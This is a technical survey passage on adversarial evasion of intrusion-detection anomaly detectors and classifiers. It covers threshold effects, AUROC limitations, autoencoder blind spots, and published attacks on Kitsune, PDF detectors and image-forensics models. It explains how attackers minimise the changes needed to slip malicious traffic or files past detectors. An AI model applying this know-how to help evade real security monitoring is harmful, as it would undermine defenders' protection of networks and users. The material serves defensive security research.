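| Kitsune (Gaussian mixture) | 43.6 | 16.6 | 27.0 | 62 | 83 |
| DAGMM | 60.8 | 35.2 | 25.6 | 42 | 65 |
| BiGAN | 49.3 | 35.7 | 13.6 | 28 | 64 |

The attack's success against Kitsune could be reported as a 27-point fall in the detection rate, as 62% of previously detected attacks escaping, or as 83% of all attacks escaping. About two-thirds of that 83% would have escaped without any alteration. Which detectors look alike also depends on the measure. Detection rates fell by almost the same number of points for Kitsune and DAGMM, but Kitsune lost a much larger share of its original detections. DAGMM and BiGAN missed almost the same share of all altered attacks, but BiGAN had already missed more of them before they were altered.

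A percent sign does not always show whether a study means a relative drop or a drop in percentage points. A later paper, *Enhancing Robustness Against Adversarial Examples in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Hashemi and Keller, 2020), describes Kitsune's fall as a drop of 26.74%, meaning percentage points.

The escape rates for detected inputs assume that the attack didn't cause the detector to catch any inputs it had previously missed. If it did, more of the previously detected inputs must have escaped to produce the same final rate. For example, if Kitsune began to detect 5% of the packets it had missed, the escape rate among previously detected packets would be 68%, not 62%. This could happen because Kitsune's features are running statistics, so delaying one packet also changes the scores of later ones.

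The averages give each type of attack equal weight, although Heartbleed, which steals data from a server's memory, had 11 flows and Hulk, a denial-of-service attack, had 230,124. To save computing time, Hashemi and colleagues altered only the first 25,000 packets or 5,000 flows of each attack. They do not say whether the later, unaltered traffic counts towards the final rates. If it does, the alterations had a larger effect than those rates suggest.

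### What a looser threshold does

A false-positive rate of 10% would have meant about 4 million false alarms from Kitsune over the four test days. Hashemi and Keller say that at 1%, the detectors caught too little malicious traffic to test evasion. Without evasion, the average detection rate at 1% false positives was 0.44% for Kitsune with a Gaussian mixture, 5.71% for Kitsune with its usual autoencoders, 4.91% for DAGMM and 15.05% for BiGAN. In *Detecting Anomalies in Network Systems by Leveraging Neural Networks*, Hashemi (2021) partly blames the low detection rates on Kitsune's features, which suit attacks that send many packets in a short time.

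At the 1% setting, the Gaussian-mixture version misses 99.56% of the malicious packets without any attack, so even a perfect attack could lower its detection rate by only 0.44 points.

Hashemi and Keller's own detector, RePO+, shows the opposite case. It hides random parts of each input, uses an autoencoder to fill them in, and combines the lowest errors from many trials. At a 10% false-positive rate, a version of the packet attack adapted to RePO+ reduced the detector's average detection rate by 2.36 points, to 62.07%. About 38% of malicious packets escaped, but nearly all of them had escaped before the attack. The attack got only about 4% of the previously detected packets through.

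Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also makes evasion cheaper. For an input $x$, the smallest change that avoids an alarm has size

$$c_t(x) = \min_{\delta} \lVert \delta \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad s(x+\delta) \le t$$

A change that evades the detector at one threshold also evades it at any higher threshold, so $c_t(x)$ never increases as $t$ rises. If the detector misses the unchanged input, $c_t(x)$ is zero.

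However, a reported success rate can fall when the threshold rises. Suppose three harmful inputs score 3, 4 and 12, and an attack can lower any score by 3. With a threshold of 2, the detector flags all three originals but only one altered input, so the attack succeeds against two-thirds of the detected inputs. With a threshold of 5, the detector flags only the input that scores 12, and still flags it after the attack. The success rate against detected inputs is then zero, although the same two altered inputs go undetected in both cases. A detector with a high threshold can therefore appear resistant to attack because it already missed the inputs that were easy to disguise.

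A detector's ordinary accuracy may show little of how much the threshold matters to an attacker. Clements, Yang and colleagues (2019) tried thresholds from 0 to 20 for KitNET on the Mirai traffic in *Rallying Adversarial Techniques against Deep Learning for Network Security*. The false-positive and false-negative rates hardly changed across the middle of that range, and they judged any threshold from 0.05 to 1 appropriate. But a packet has to score below 0.05 to escape when the threshold is 0.05, and only below 1 when it is 1.

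The threshold also affects how often attacks on supervised classifiers succeed. *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (2017) tested the EvadeHC attack on PDFrate, which detects malicious PDF files. With PDFrate's threshold at 0.45, the attack found an evasive version of every file. Its success rate fell to 68% at a threshold of 0.40 and 35% at 0.35, even though PDFrate's designers had reported that moving the threshold between 0.2 and 0.8 had a negligible effect on accuracy. If a study compares a classifier at its default threshold with an anomaly detector at a chosen false-positive rate, any difference in attack success may therefore be due as much to the thresholds as to the kinds of model.

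Researchers working on physical systems measure this trade-off more directly. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks in Industrial Control Systems*, plot the damage an undetected attacker can do against the average time between false alarms. They consider a detector better if it permits less damage at the same false-alarm level. *Resilient Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control for Autonomous Vehicles Using Machine Learning* (2021) chooses a threshold in a similar way. It finds the smallest false reading the detector can catch at each setting, then picks the setting with the fewest false positives among those that catch small enough false readings.

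For intrusion detectors in cars, *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation* (2025) reports both the detection rate under attack and how much the attack changed the malicious packets. It measures the largest change to any one feature of each malicious packet, on a scale from 0 to 1, and averages these values. The average shows how heavily an attack had to alter its traffic.

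### What AUROC leaves out

Many studies summarise a detector by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve shows the detection rate at each false-positive rate. AUROC is the probability that a random harmful input scores higher than a random normal one, with ties counting half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

AUROC covers all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%, most of which no operator would accept. Rates below 1% contribute at most 0.01 to the AUROC. A detector that caught nothing at false-positive rates up to 1% and everything at higher rates would have an AUROC of 0.99.

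An evasion attack can also succeed completely while hardly changing the AUROC. Suppose normal inputs have scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the threshold is 0.99, which gives a false-positive rate of 1%. An attacker who lowers every harmful input's score to 0.98 escapes detection every time. The AUROC is still 0.98, because the altered inputs score higher than 98% of normal ones. The attacker only has to get the score below the threshold and has no reason to make the input look typical.

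AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores. If every harmful input scores above every normal one, AUROC is 1 whether the harmful inputs' scores are just above the threshold or far above it, although the difficulty of evasion may be very different.

### How much counting explains in the direct comparison

In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, KitNET missed about 6% of the unaltered malicious packets, yet JSMA's success rate against it was only 1.21%. Similarly, DiFF-RF missed about 12%, but JSMA's success rate was 4.56%. Zhang and colleagues define the success rate as the percentage of altered examples that evade the detector, but they don't say how they treat inputs that the detector missed before they were altered.

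If KitNET's 94% detection rate and JSMA's 1.21% success rate come from the same packets, the success rate has two possible explanations. Zhang and colleagues may have left out the packets that KitNET already missed. JSMA would then have got 1.21% of the detected packets through, and about 7% of all malicious packets would have escaped. If they instead counted every malicious packet, JSMA made the traffic look more anomalous to KitNET. The detection rate would have risen from 94% to almost 99%, and KitNET would have caught about four-fifths of the packets it had previously missed.

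Under either explanation, the way missed packets are counted accounts for little of the difference between KitNET and the MLP. JSMA succeeded 89.97% of the time against the MLP, which had a recall of 93%. If the published rates cover only detected packets, adding the missed ones raises the share that escapes detection to about 91% for the MLP and 7% for KitNET, and the gap narrows from 89 points to 84.

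## Having to enter the normal region instead of crossing a class boundary

In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, JSMA's success rate is more than 80 percentage points higher against the MLP than against KitNET, regardless of how the packets that KitNET already missed are counted. A common explanation for gaps like this is that an attacker has to move an input into a limited region around the normal data to evade an anomaly detector. To evade a supervised classifier, the attacker can move the input to any point on the far side of the class boundary, including one unlike anything in the training data.

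*Improving the Security of Image Manipulation Detection through One-and-a-half-class Multiple Classification* (Barni, Nowroozi and Tondi, 2019) gives the example of a classifier trained to tell unprocessed photographs from filtered ones. Like the earlier one-feature classifier that accepted −100, it must put every input in one of its two classes. If the input is a line drawing or a cartoon, its choice is likely to be close to random.

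Let $A$ be the set of inputs that the classifier accepts and $N$ the detector's normal region. As with $c_t(x)$ earlier, let $c_A(x)$ be the size of the smallest change to $x$ that evades the classifier by moving $x$ into $A$, and $c_N(x)$ the size of the smallest change that evades the detector by moving $x$ into $N$. If $N$ lies entirely inside $A$, every change that gets $x$ into $N$ also gets it into $A$, so $c_N(x) \ge c_A(x)$. The inequality does not determine how much larger the change must be for the detector, and it can fail if part of $N$ lies outside $A$.

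### An example with two features

Suppose normal data have two independent features, each following a standard Gaussian distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). A linear classifier flags any input whose first feature exceeds 3. A one-class detector accepts every input inside a circle around the origin. A circle of radius $r$ holds a share $1 - e^{-r^2/2}$ of the normal data, so the circle that holds 99% has a radius of 3.03.

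An attacker can get a harmful input at (6, 4) past the classifier by lowering its first feature from 6 to 3, a change of 3 units. The altered input, (3, 4), is 5 units from the origin, so the detector still flags it. Lowering the first feature further doesn't help, because even (0, 4) is 4 units from the origin, beyond the detector's threshold of 3.03. The smallest change that evades the detector moves the input 4.18 units straight toward the origin, reducing its distance from 7.21 to 3.03. The input ends up near (2.5, 1.7), where it also evades the classifier.

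An attack built against the classifier therefore fails against the detector, while the smallest change that evades the detector also evades the classifier. The difference comes from the second feature, which the classifier ignores. For a harmful input at (6, 0), the second feature is already normal. This input has to move a distance of 3 to evade the classifier but only 2.97 to evade the detector, because the detector's circle extends just past the classifier's boundary.

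The detector has an advantage because its false-positive rate is 1%, while the classifier's is only 0.13%. The table adds a classifier whose boundary is moved to give the same 1% rate, and a detector that accepts a square region instead of a circular one.

| Model | False-positive rate | Cost from (6, 4) | Cost from (6, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, boundary at 3 | 0.13% | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Classifier, boundary at 2.33 | 1% | 3.67 | 3.67 |
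| Detector, circle of radius 3.03 | 1% | 4.18 | 2.97 |
| Detector, square from −2.81 to 2.81 | 1% | 3.41 | 3.19 |

At equal false-positive rates, the circle's advantage at (6, 4) shrinks from 1.18 to about 0.5, and evading the square takes a smaller change than evading the classifier. The classifier with its boundary at 2.33 would also flag the altered input near (2.5, 1.7), so the smallest change that evades the circle no longer evades both models. The inequality $c_N(x) \ge c_A(x)$ is no longer guaranteed, because if two regions each hold 99% of this normal data, neither can fit strictly inside the other. The anomaly detector still has an advantage against harmful inputs that are abnormal in ways the classifier ignores.

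### An attack that heads for normal data

The argument goes back to Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper first published in 2013. Their attack lowers a classifier's output $g(x)$, which is positive for inputs that the classifier calls harmful. Following $g$ alone can lead the attack into regions with no training data, where the value of $g$ is largely arbitrary. To prevent this, they added a term that rewards closeness to legitimate examples:

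$$\min_{x}\; g(x) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} k\!\left(\frac{x - x_i}{h}\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x^0) \le d_{\max}$$

Here $x^0$ is the original harmful input and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are legitimate examples. The function $k$ is large when $x$ is close to an example, $h$ sets how far each example's influence extends, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the whole term. The total change can be at most $d_{\max}$. In the two-feature example, $g(x)$ could be the first feature minus 3. With $\lambda = 0$, the attack would change only the first feature until it reached the distance limit, leaving the second at 4. With a positive $\lambda$, the added term also lowers the second feature, which moves the input towards the normal data.

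Biggio and colleagues first showed the effect on handwritten digits, altering a 3 so that a linear support vector machine (SVM) would read it as a 7. Without the added term, the attack fooled the SVM with an image that barely resembled a 7, but with it the attack eventually produced something like a blend of the two digits.

They then attacked detectors of malicious PDF files, using 500 malicious and 500 harmless files. The features were counts of about 100 keywords that describe a file's structure. The attacker could add up to 50 keywords but remove none, since removing an object can break the file. With the false-positive rate fixed at 0.5%, adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to evade a linear SVM. An SVM with a Gaussian kernel was somewhat harder to evade, and neural networks seemed much more resistant.

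However, that resistance came largely from the search method. Far from the boundary, the neural networks' output hardly changed, so the gradient was close to zero and the attack stopped after a few steps. With the density term added, the attack evaded the neural networks far more often. It also did better against a Gaussian-kernel SVM when the attacker had full knowledge of the model, but worse against linear SVMs, because moving toward legitimate data was a detour. A low success rate under a gradient attack may mean only that the search got stuck, even if a small change to the sample would evade detection.

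This study attacked only supervised classifiers, so it did not measure how well one-class detectors resist attack. Its conclusions suggest designing classifiers to enclose the normal data. If a classifier accepts only a tight region around the legitimate examples, an attacker has to imitate those examples more closely, which may be impossible when the file or packet must still contain a working exploit. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) repeated the advice and proposed penalising a classifier during training for accepting "blind spots", regions where data of any kind are rare. The artificial points that Zhou and colleagues scattered across the input space, described earlier, have a similar effect. In both works, Biggio and colleagues warned that tighter enclosure may raise the false-positive rate.

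### Combining one-class and two-class models

A supervised classifier uses information about known attacks that a one-class classifier lacks. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2015), in *One-and-a-half-class multiple classifier systems for secure learning against evasion attacks*, therefore proposed combining the two. They reported that in spam and malware detection, the combination made evasion harder without significantly reducing accuracy on unaltered inputs.

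Barni and colleagues later built a combined model to detect manipulated photographs. Three SVMs first analyse each image using 686 features that describe how neighbouring pixels differ. One was trained on unprocessed images, one on manipulated images, and one on both. A final one-class SVM then decides whether their combined outputs look like those for an unprocessed image.

Barni and colleagues tested three manipulations, which were enlarging an image by 30%, applying a median filter (which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood), and enhancing local contrast. An attacker with full knowledge of the target then altered the pixels of 100 images per manipulation to make them pass as unprocessed. They attacked the two-class SVM and the combined model in separate runs, and checked whether the altered images also fooled the other SVMs. They measured distortion as the mean squared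 change in pixel values.

| Measure | Resizing | Median filter | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attack on the two-class SVM** | | | |
| Fools the two-class SVM | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fools the one-class SVM for unprocessed images | 1% | 4% | 20% |
| Fools the combined model | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Distortion | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| **Attack on the combined model** | | | |
| Fools the two-class SVM | 100% | 100% | 100% |
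| Fools the one-class SVM for unprocessed images | 1% | 20% | 23% |
| Fools the combined model | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Distortion | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.43 |

The pattern matches the two-feature example. Attacks on the two-class SVM rarely fooled the one-class SVM and never fooled the combined model, while attacks on the combined model always fooled the two-class SVM too. But the attack on the two-class SVM stopped as soon as it crossed the boundary, so a version that pushed further might have fooled the other models more often. The one-class SVM also made errors without any attack, especially on contrast enhancement (AUROC 0.95), so it may have missed some of that 20% anyway.

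Evading the combined model took 1.6 to 2.7 times as much distortion as evading the two-class SVM, but an attacker who knows the combined model can still fool it every time. Even the largest average distortion, 0.60, corresponds to a typical change of less than one grey level on a scale of 0 to 255.

Most of the images that fooled the combined model stayed outside the one-class SVM's region (99% of them for resizing), so this extra distortion does not measure how much is needed to enter that region. Barni and colleagues attribute the attack's success mainly to the two-class SVM, whose output was badly wrong. They did not attack the one-class SVM directly, so the experiment does not show how much more distortion it would take to evade than the two-class SVM.

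Supervised classifiers also differ widely in how hard they are to attack. Barni and colleagues used JSMA to attack a convolutional neural network trained on the same three tasks. The average distortion was 0.055 for resizing and 0.094 for median filtering, roughly half of what the two-class SVM required, but for contrast enhancement it was 0.347, which was more than the SVM required. The comparison is rough because the attacks differed, but for resizing and median filtering, the choice of classifier seems to have mattered about as much as adding one-class models. Enclosure also cannot explain the tree classifiers' resistance to JSMA, described earlier.

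### How tight the region is

The geometric argument assumes that the detector accepts little besides normal data, which is harder to achieve with many features. If the two-feature example had 686 independent Gaussian features, as many as Barni and colleagues used, a sphere holding 99% of the normal data would need a radius of about 27.8, because ordinary variations in hundreds of features add up. A harmful input with a first feature of 6 and ordinary values for all the others would have an average squared distance from the centre of 685 + 36 = 721, below the limit of about 775. The detector would accept roughly 93% of such inputs unaltered, while a classifier that flags first features above 3 would catch them all.

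Learning the normal distribution more accurately cannot easily fix this, because the sphere is already the smallest region that holds 99% of this data. Real features usually depend on one another, which leaves normal data less room to vary, but the detector has to learn those dependencies from a limited sample.

The one-class SVMs in the photograph experiment learned useful regions in 686 dimensions. Their AUROCs on unaltered images ranged from 0.95 to 0.99. However, Barni and colleagues chose the SVMs' settings by testing them on both unprocessed and manipulated images, and gave missed manipulations four times the weight of false alarms. An operator with only normal data cannot tune a detector this way.

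The normal regions also worked poorly on images that had undergone ordinary processing. When Barni and colleagues compressed the images as JPEG files at a quality setting of 85, the one-class SVM for unprocessed images was right only 71% of the time in the resizing task, compared with 90% for the two-class SVM and 88% for the combined model. These accuracies do not separate false alarms from misses, but they suggest that the region fitted the particular conditions of the training images.

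Some detectors do not enclose the normal data. An autoencoder can give low scores to inputs far from its training data, such as the point (100, 100) in the earlier example, and an attacker may find such inputs easier to reach than the normal data.

### Implicit and explicit boundaries

*IDSForge* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) notes that most deep anomaly detectors compare a single score with a threshold, without explicitly defining which inputs they accept. It argues that such implicit boundaries are sensitive to small changes in the input. If so, an attacker might need only a small change to get a harmful input accepted, contrary to what the geometric argument suggests. However, the paper raises this problem as a cause of false alarms. A boundary that wrongly excludes slightly unusual normal traffic is not necessarily easy to cross from the harmful side, where inputs may lie much further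 away.

Fu and colleagues' alternative is a detector that learns explicit ranges for traffic features. For example, given an encrypted web connection with 14 forward packets and a mean packet length of 512 bytes, it might learn to accept connections with 9 to 22 forward packets and a mean length of 430 to 610 bytes. Each set of ranges defines a box in feature space, and a server's normal region is the union of all its boxes. They trained the detector on normal traffic alone and report an F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, of at least 98.79% on each of six datasets.

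Explicit rules make it easy to calculate how much an attacker must change a harmful connection to evade detection. Under the example rule, a connection with 30 forward packets and a mean length of 700 bytes would have to come down to 22 packets and 610 bytes. An attacker who obtained the rules could do the same calculation for every box and choose the one that requires the smallest change. Each rule limits only the features that the model selects for it, which keeps the rule short but leaves the other features unrestricted. A harmful connection that satisfies the selected ranges will pass even if its remaining features are highly unusual. A region built from readable rules can therefore contain the kind of blind spots that Biggio and colleagues wanted to remove.

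### Attacks that resemble natural data

If detectors catch altered inputs because they look unnatural, attackers can try to make them look natural. *NetDiffuser* (Kumar, Tayeen and colleagues, 2026) did this with a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to turn random noise into realistic data by removing the noise in small steps.

NetDiffuser starts from a real network flow, adds noise, and then removes it step by step. After each step, a standard attack such as FGSM or PGD pushes the target classifier towards an error by changing only features that are weakly correlated with the rest. Changing these features is less likely to make them contradict others. In the CIC-IDS2017 data, 30 of the 77 features were weakly correlated in this way. The next noise-removal step pulls the flow back towards realistic values.

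Kumar and colleagues use the term "anomaly detector" in the loose sense described earlier, but they attack supervised classifiers. NetDiffuser was meant to evade two detectors of adversarial inputs, which are designed to distinguish altered flows from unaltered ones. The first, Artifact, estimates how densely the training data surround an input in the classifier's last hidden layer, and combines this with a measure of the classifier's uncertainty. The second, MANDA, looks for inputs whose position relative to the data conflicts with the classifier's output, or that lie close to the classifier's boundary.

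The table compares ordinary FGSM with the NetDiffuser version of FGSM, using a classifier with one hidden layer. UNSW-NB15 and CICDDoS2019 are two other public intrusion datasets. Accuracy is the share of altered flows that the classifier labels correctly, before any filtering.

| Dataset | Artifact, AUROC | MANDA, AUROC | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.999 → 0.502 | 0.918 → 0.758 | 16.4% → 65.7% |
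| CIC-IDS2017 | 0.990 → 0.525 | 0.890 → 0.858 | 5.6% → 70.1% |
| CICDDoS2019 | 0.941 → 0.632 | 0.993 → 0.922 | 1.3% → 94.9% |

Artifact's performance dropped almost to chance on two of the datasets, while MANDA's dropped much less. So a density check can work very well against standard attacks but fail against attacks that aim for realistic data. This weakens any claim that altered inputs must look unusual.

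But the NetDiffuser flows also fooled the classifier far less often. On CICDDoS2019, the classifier still got 94.9% of them right, compared with 99.8% of the original flows. Barely altered flows are hard to tell from unaltered ones, so some of Artifact's decline may reflect weaker attacks. Staying close to real data seems to limit what an attack can achieve, much as expected from the geometric argument.

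An altered flow can resemble real data without entering the normal region. Kumar and colleagues trained the diffusion model on both normal and malicious flows, so an altered flow could look realistic because it resembles a known attack. An anomaly detector trained only on normal traffic might still flag it.

Kumar and colleagues calculate an attack's success rate as the relative fall in accuracy after MANDA has filtered the traffic, and the filter itself causes some of that fall. On UNSW-NB15, filtering raised the classifier's accuracy under ordinary FGSM from 16.4% to 62.2%, but lowered it under the NetDiffuser version from 65.7% to 46.8%. NetDiffuser's success rate in this test is therefore 47% with the filter, compared with 26% without it.

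## How the anomaly score responds to changes in the input

To move a harmful input into the normal region, an attacker has to find changes that lower its anomaly score. When the target is a neural-network classifier, attackers usually follow a gradient, which tends to be useful because training pushes the outputs for normal and harmful examples apart. Training an anomaly detector on normal data lowers the scores of that data, but does not determine the score of a harmful input or how that score changes as the input changes.

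### The gradient of the reconstruction error

Let $r(x) = d(e(x))$ be an autoencoder's reconstruction of the input $x$. The difference $x - r(x)$, called the residual, is the part of the input that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. If the attacker changes $x$ by a small amount $\delta$, the reconstruction changes too, by about $J\delta$. Here $J$ is the Jacobian of $r$, a matrix that gives the effect of each input feature on each reconstructed feature. The residual therefore changes by about $(I - J)\delta$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Since the score is the squared length of the residual, its gradient is

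$$\nabla s(x) = 2\,(I - J)^\top \big(x - r(x)\big)$$

Moving the input towards its reconstruction can lower the score only slightly, or even raise it, because the reconstruction moves as well. An attacker who leaves out $J$ treats the reconstruction as fixed and misses this effect. Take a single feature with a value of 10 and a reconstruction of 8, which gives a score of 4. The attacker lowers the value to 9. If the reconstruction stayed at 8, the score would fall to 1. With $J = 0.9$, the reconstruction drops to 7.1 and the score falls only to 3.61. With $J = 1.5$, the reconstruction drops to 6.5 and the score rises to 6.25, so the attacker would have to raise the value to lower the score.

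Training the autoencoder to reproduce normal inputs closely constrains $J$ near those inputs. The autoencoder preserves changes in the directions in which normal data vary, so $(I - J)\delta$ is close to zero for those changes. Training does not directly constrain $J$ near harmful inputs. The gradient there may be weak, or it may lead to a point where the score stops falling while still above the threshold.

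In *ARAE*, Salehi, Arya and colleagues (2020) trained autoencoders on adversarially altered images. The detector was worse when the alterations were chosen to raise the reconstruction error than when they were chosen to shift the encoder's code. Salehi and colleagues attribute this to the encoder and decoder being almost inverses of each other, which lets the decoder suppress a disturbance in the code. Reconstruction-based scores can still be sensitive to small changes. When they used PGD to raise the reconstruction error of normal handwritten digits, one competing detector's AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.17. That attack causes false alarms rather than helping anomalies evade detection.

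### Missing and awkward gradients

An isolation forest has no usable gradient because its score changes only in jumps, but these can be very small. In a forest of 100 trees, each built from 256 points, changing an input so that it passes through one more split in one tree lowers a score of 0.76 by about 0.0005. An attacker who can see exact scores would notice this, keep the change and try another. Biggio and colleagues likewise expected that search heuristics could extend their gradient attack to decision trees. Each trial change must be large enough to cross a split, since smaller ones leave the score unchanged.

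KitNET has a gradient, but it runs through two layers of autoencoders. If $z$ is the list of rescaled errors from the first layer, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x s = \left(\frac{\partial z}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_z s$$

The matrix $\partial z / \partial x$ describes how each group's error responds to the packet's features, and $\nabla_z s$ describes how the final score responds to those errors. Both contain an $I - J$ term from their own autoencoders. A root-mean-square error has no gradient wherever the reconstruction is exact.

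The final autoencoder can raise the anomaly score even when an attacker lowers one group's error. Suppose KitNET has two groups of features whose errors normally rise and fall together, and the final autoencoder reconstructs any pair of errors as two copies of their average. A packet with errors of 0.8 and 0.2 then scores 0.3. The attacker can bring the score to zero by lowering the larger error to 0.2 or by raising the smaller one to 0.8. If both errors start at 0.8, the score is already zero, and lowering one of them to 0.2 raises the score to 0.3. An attacker who disguises one group of features at a time may therefore make the packet more suspicious.

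Such obstacles make an attack method harder to use, but they do not affect $c_t(x)$, the size of the smallest change that evades the detector. Researchers have also worked around them. Clements and colleagues rebuilt KitNET in TensorFlow, a software library that computes gradients automatically, and the rebuilt version's outputs differed from the original's by an average of only $5.71 \times 10^{-7}$. *FedDef* (2022), a study of intrusion detectors that several parties train jointly, adapted FGSM, PGD and C&W to Kitsune by aiming them at the anomaly score, as described earlier.

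### A linear autoencoder

The earlier autoencoder with a one-number code is simple enough to work out completely. Its normal data lie on the line $x_1 = x_2$, this time between (0, 0) and (10, 10). It reconstructs every input as the nearest point on the line, so the score is

$$s(x) = \frac{(x_1 - x_2)^2}{2}$$

The point (9, 5) has the reconstruction (7, 7) and a score of 8. Its gradient is (4, −4), so the attacker can reduce the score fastest by lowering $x_1$ and raising $x_2$ by equal amounts. If the threshold is 2, moving to (8, 6), a distance of 1.41, is just enough to evade detection. For any flagged input $x$ with score $s(x)$ and threshold $t$, the smallest evading change has size $\sqrt{s(x)} - \sqrt{t}$.

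An attack on a classifier may move the same input in a different direction. If the classifier flags inputs with $x_2$ above 3, the attacker evades it by lowering $x_2$ from 5 to 3, which raises the anomaly score from 8 to 18. If it instead flags inputs with $x_1$ above 7, the attacker lowers $x_1$ to 7, and the resulting input (7, 5) scores 2 and also evades the detector. Which change the attacker makes depends on how the classifier was trained, not on the anomaly score.

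The detector accepts every input within 1.41 of the line, however far along the line it is. The point (50, 50) scores 0, although the normal data end at (10, 10). Some harmful inputs can therefore evade detection with a much smaller change. An input at (60, 50) scores 50 and is accepted if it moves only 5.66, to (56, 54). If the detector accepted only inputs within 1.41 of the actual normal data, the same input would have to move 62.6. The argument that an attacker has to enter a limited region around the normal data does not apply to a detector like this one, because its normal region is unbounded.

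Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, prove the general result. They begin with principal component analysis, which finds the $d$ directions in which the data vary most. If the columns of a matrix $V$ hold these directions and the data have an average of zero, the reconstruction of $x$ is $VV^\top x$. The directions are perpendicular and have length 1, so $V^\top V = I$. For any list of $d$ numbers $c$, the input $a = Vc$ then satisfies

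$$VV^\top a = V(V^\top V)c = Vc = a$$

The reconstruction is exact, so the score is zero. The attacker can make the numbers in $c$ as large as they like, so $a$ can lie at any distance from the training data. A fully trained linear autoencoder finds the same $d$-dimensional space, so the result holds for it too.

### Low scores far from the data

Most autoencoders are nonlinear, which can remove part of the region. The most common nonlinear unit, the ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If the example's code becomes $\max(0, (x_1 + x_2)/2)$, scores for the normal data don't change, because its features are never negative. The point (50, 50) also still scores 0. But (−50, −50) now has a code of zero and a reconstruction of (0, 0), which gives it a score of 5,000, so the low-scoring strip now extends indefinitely only in the positive direction.

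Bouman and Heskes argue that larger ReLU networks can behave the same way. Beyond the edge of the training data, there may be no more units that switch on or off, so the network is linear from there on. To test this, they trained small autoencoders on artificial data with two features. Each dataset had 100 points from one bell-shaped cluster, 100 from each of two clusters, or 100 from a curve with added noise. They then mapped where the average squared error fell below 0.1.

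The ReLU network trained on one cluster reconstructed a region well outside the data almost perfectly, with lower errors than in much of the area the normal data occupied. The networks trained on the curve also had such regions, even with a deeper design. When the training data formed two clusters, an area between them also had low anomaly scores.

Networks with sigmoid units, whose output levels off at both extremes, did better. With a single cluster, the region of low error ended roughly where the data did. But with two clusters, a band of low error ran between them, and many points in that band scored lower than many normal points. Sigmoid units are also harder to train in deep networks because their gradients shrink from layer to layer.

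Bouman and Heskes found similar failures with real images. They trained an autoencoder that compressed each image to a code of two numbers, using handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s from the MNIST dataset. To search for low scores, they decoded a grid of these codes and measured the autoencoder's reconstruction error on each resulting image. One image had an error of 0.014, while the lowest error for any training digit was 8.47. It shared some strokes with the training digits but did not look like any of them. Another autoencoder, trained on 0s and 1s, reconstructed a blend of the two with an error of 0.022, compared with at least 1.61 for the real digits.

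An autoencoder with a large code can learn to copy any input. A code of two numbers is far too short for that, so copying cannot explain these results.

Bouman and Heskes could easily find these failures only for some choices of digits and some random starting points for training. Sometimes a low-score region vanished after one pass through the training data and came back after the next. Some regions were harmless. One outside the bulk of the 1s, for example, contained slanted 1s, which a user would probably want the detector to accept. An operator with only normal data can't reliably tell from ordinary test results whether a particular autoencoder has a harmful region, though Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for one before relying on the autoencoder.

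They also looked for any image with a low score, which is easier than evasion because an evading attacker has to start from a particular harmful input and keep it harmful. A low-score region helps the attacker only if it contains a harmful input that the attacker can produce.

Another experiment by Salehi and colleagues shows that following the gradient can lower the anomaly score without producing a normal image. They trained an autoencoder only on 8s, adding noise to its inputs, a common way to make the learned features more stable. Then they started from random noise and repeatedly changed the image to lower its reconstruction error. The resulting images looked much less like 8s than those from an autoencoder trained with their own method. The noise-trained autoencoder also reproduced a 1 perfectly.

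### Fragile features

Another explanation for the gap in attack success concerns the features that each model learns. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that image classifiers are easy to fool because they rely on patterns that predict the correct class but that an attacker can easily change. A feature here is any function $f$ that turns an input into a number. With the two classes labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

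$$\mathbb{E}\big[y \cdot f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst change that the attacker can make from a permitted set $\Delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta} y \cdot f(x + \delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

Useful features that fail this second test are "non-robust", or fragile. For example, one measurement might be 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and a second might be 0.1 and −0.1. Both predict the class perfectly, so ordinary training rewards a classifier for using both. But an attacker who can change any measurement by 0.2 can flip the sign of only the second.

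The main evidence comes from an experiment with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Ilyas and colleagues picked a new class for each training image, altered the image slightly so that an ordinary classifier chose that class, and gave the image the new label. An image that still looked like a dog to a person might now be labeled "cat". They then trained a new classifier on only these images and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels.

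The new classifier reached 63.3% accuracy when the new labels were assigned at random, compared with 95.3% for a classifier trained normally and 10% for guessing. In a stricter version, every image from a given class received the same wrong label, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. Accuracy was still 43.7%. The small alterations must therefore have carried information about the classes.

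Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in network traffic. As they removed the non-robust features that ETA targets from a model, attacks succeeded less often, and almost never succeeded after all of these features were gone. A model trained only on the non-robust features still had high accuracy.

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that fragile features may not explain every successful attack. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls altered inputs "adversarial bugs" when they exploit blind spots in a particular set of model weights rather than features of the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the fragile patterns are useful in any general sense.

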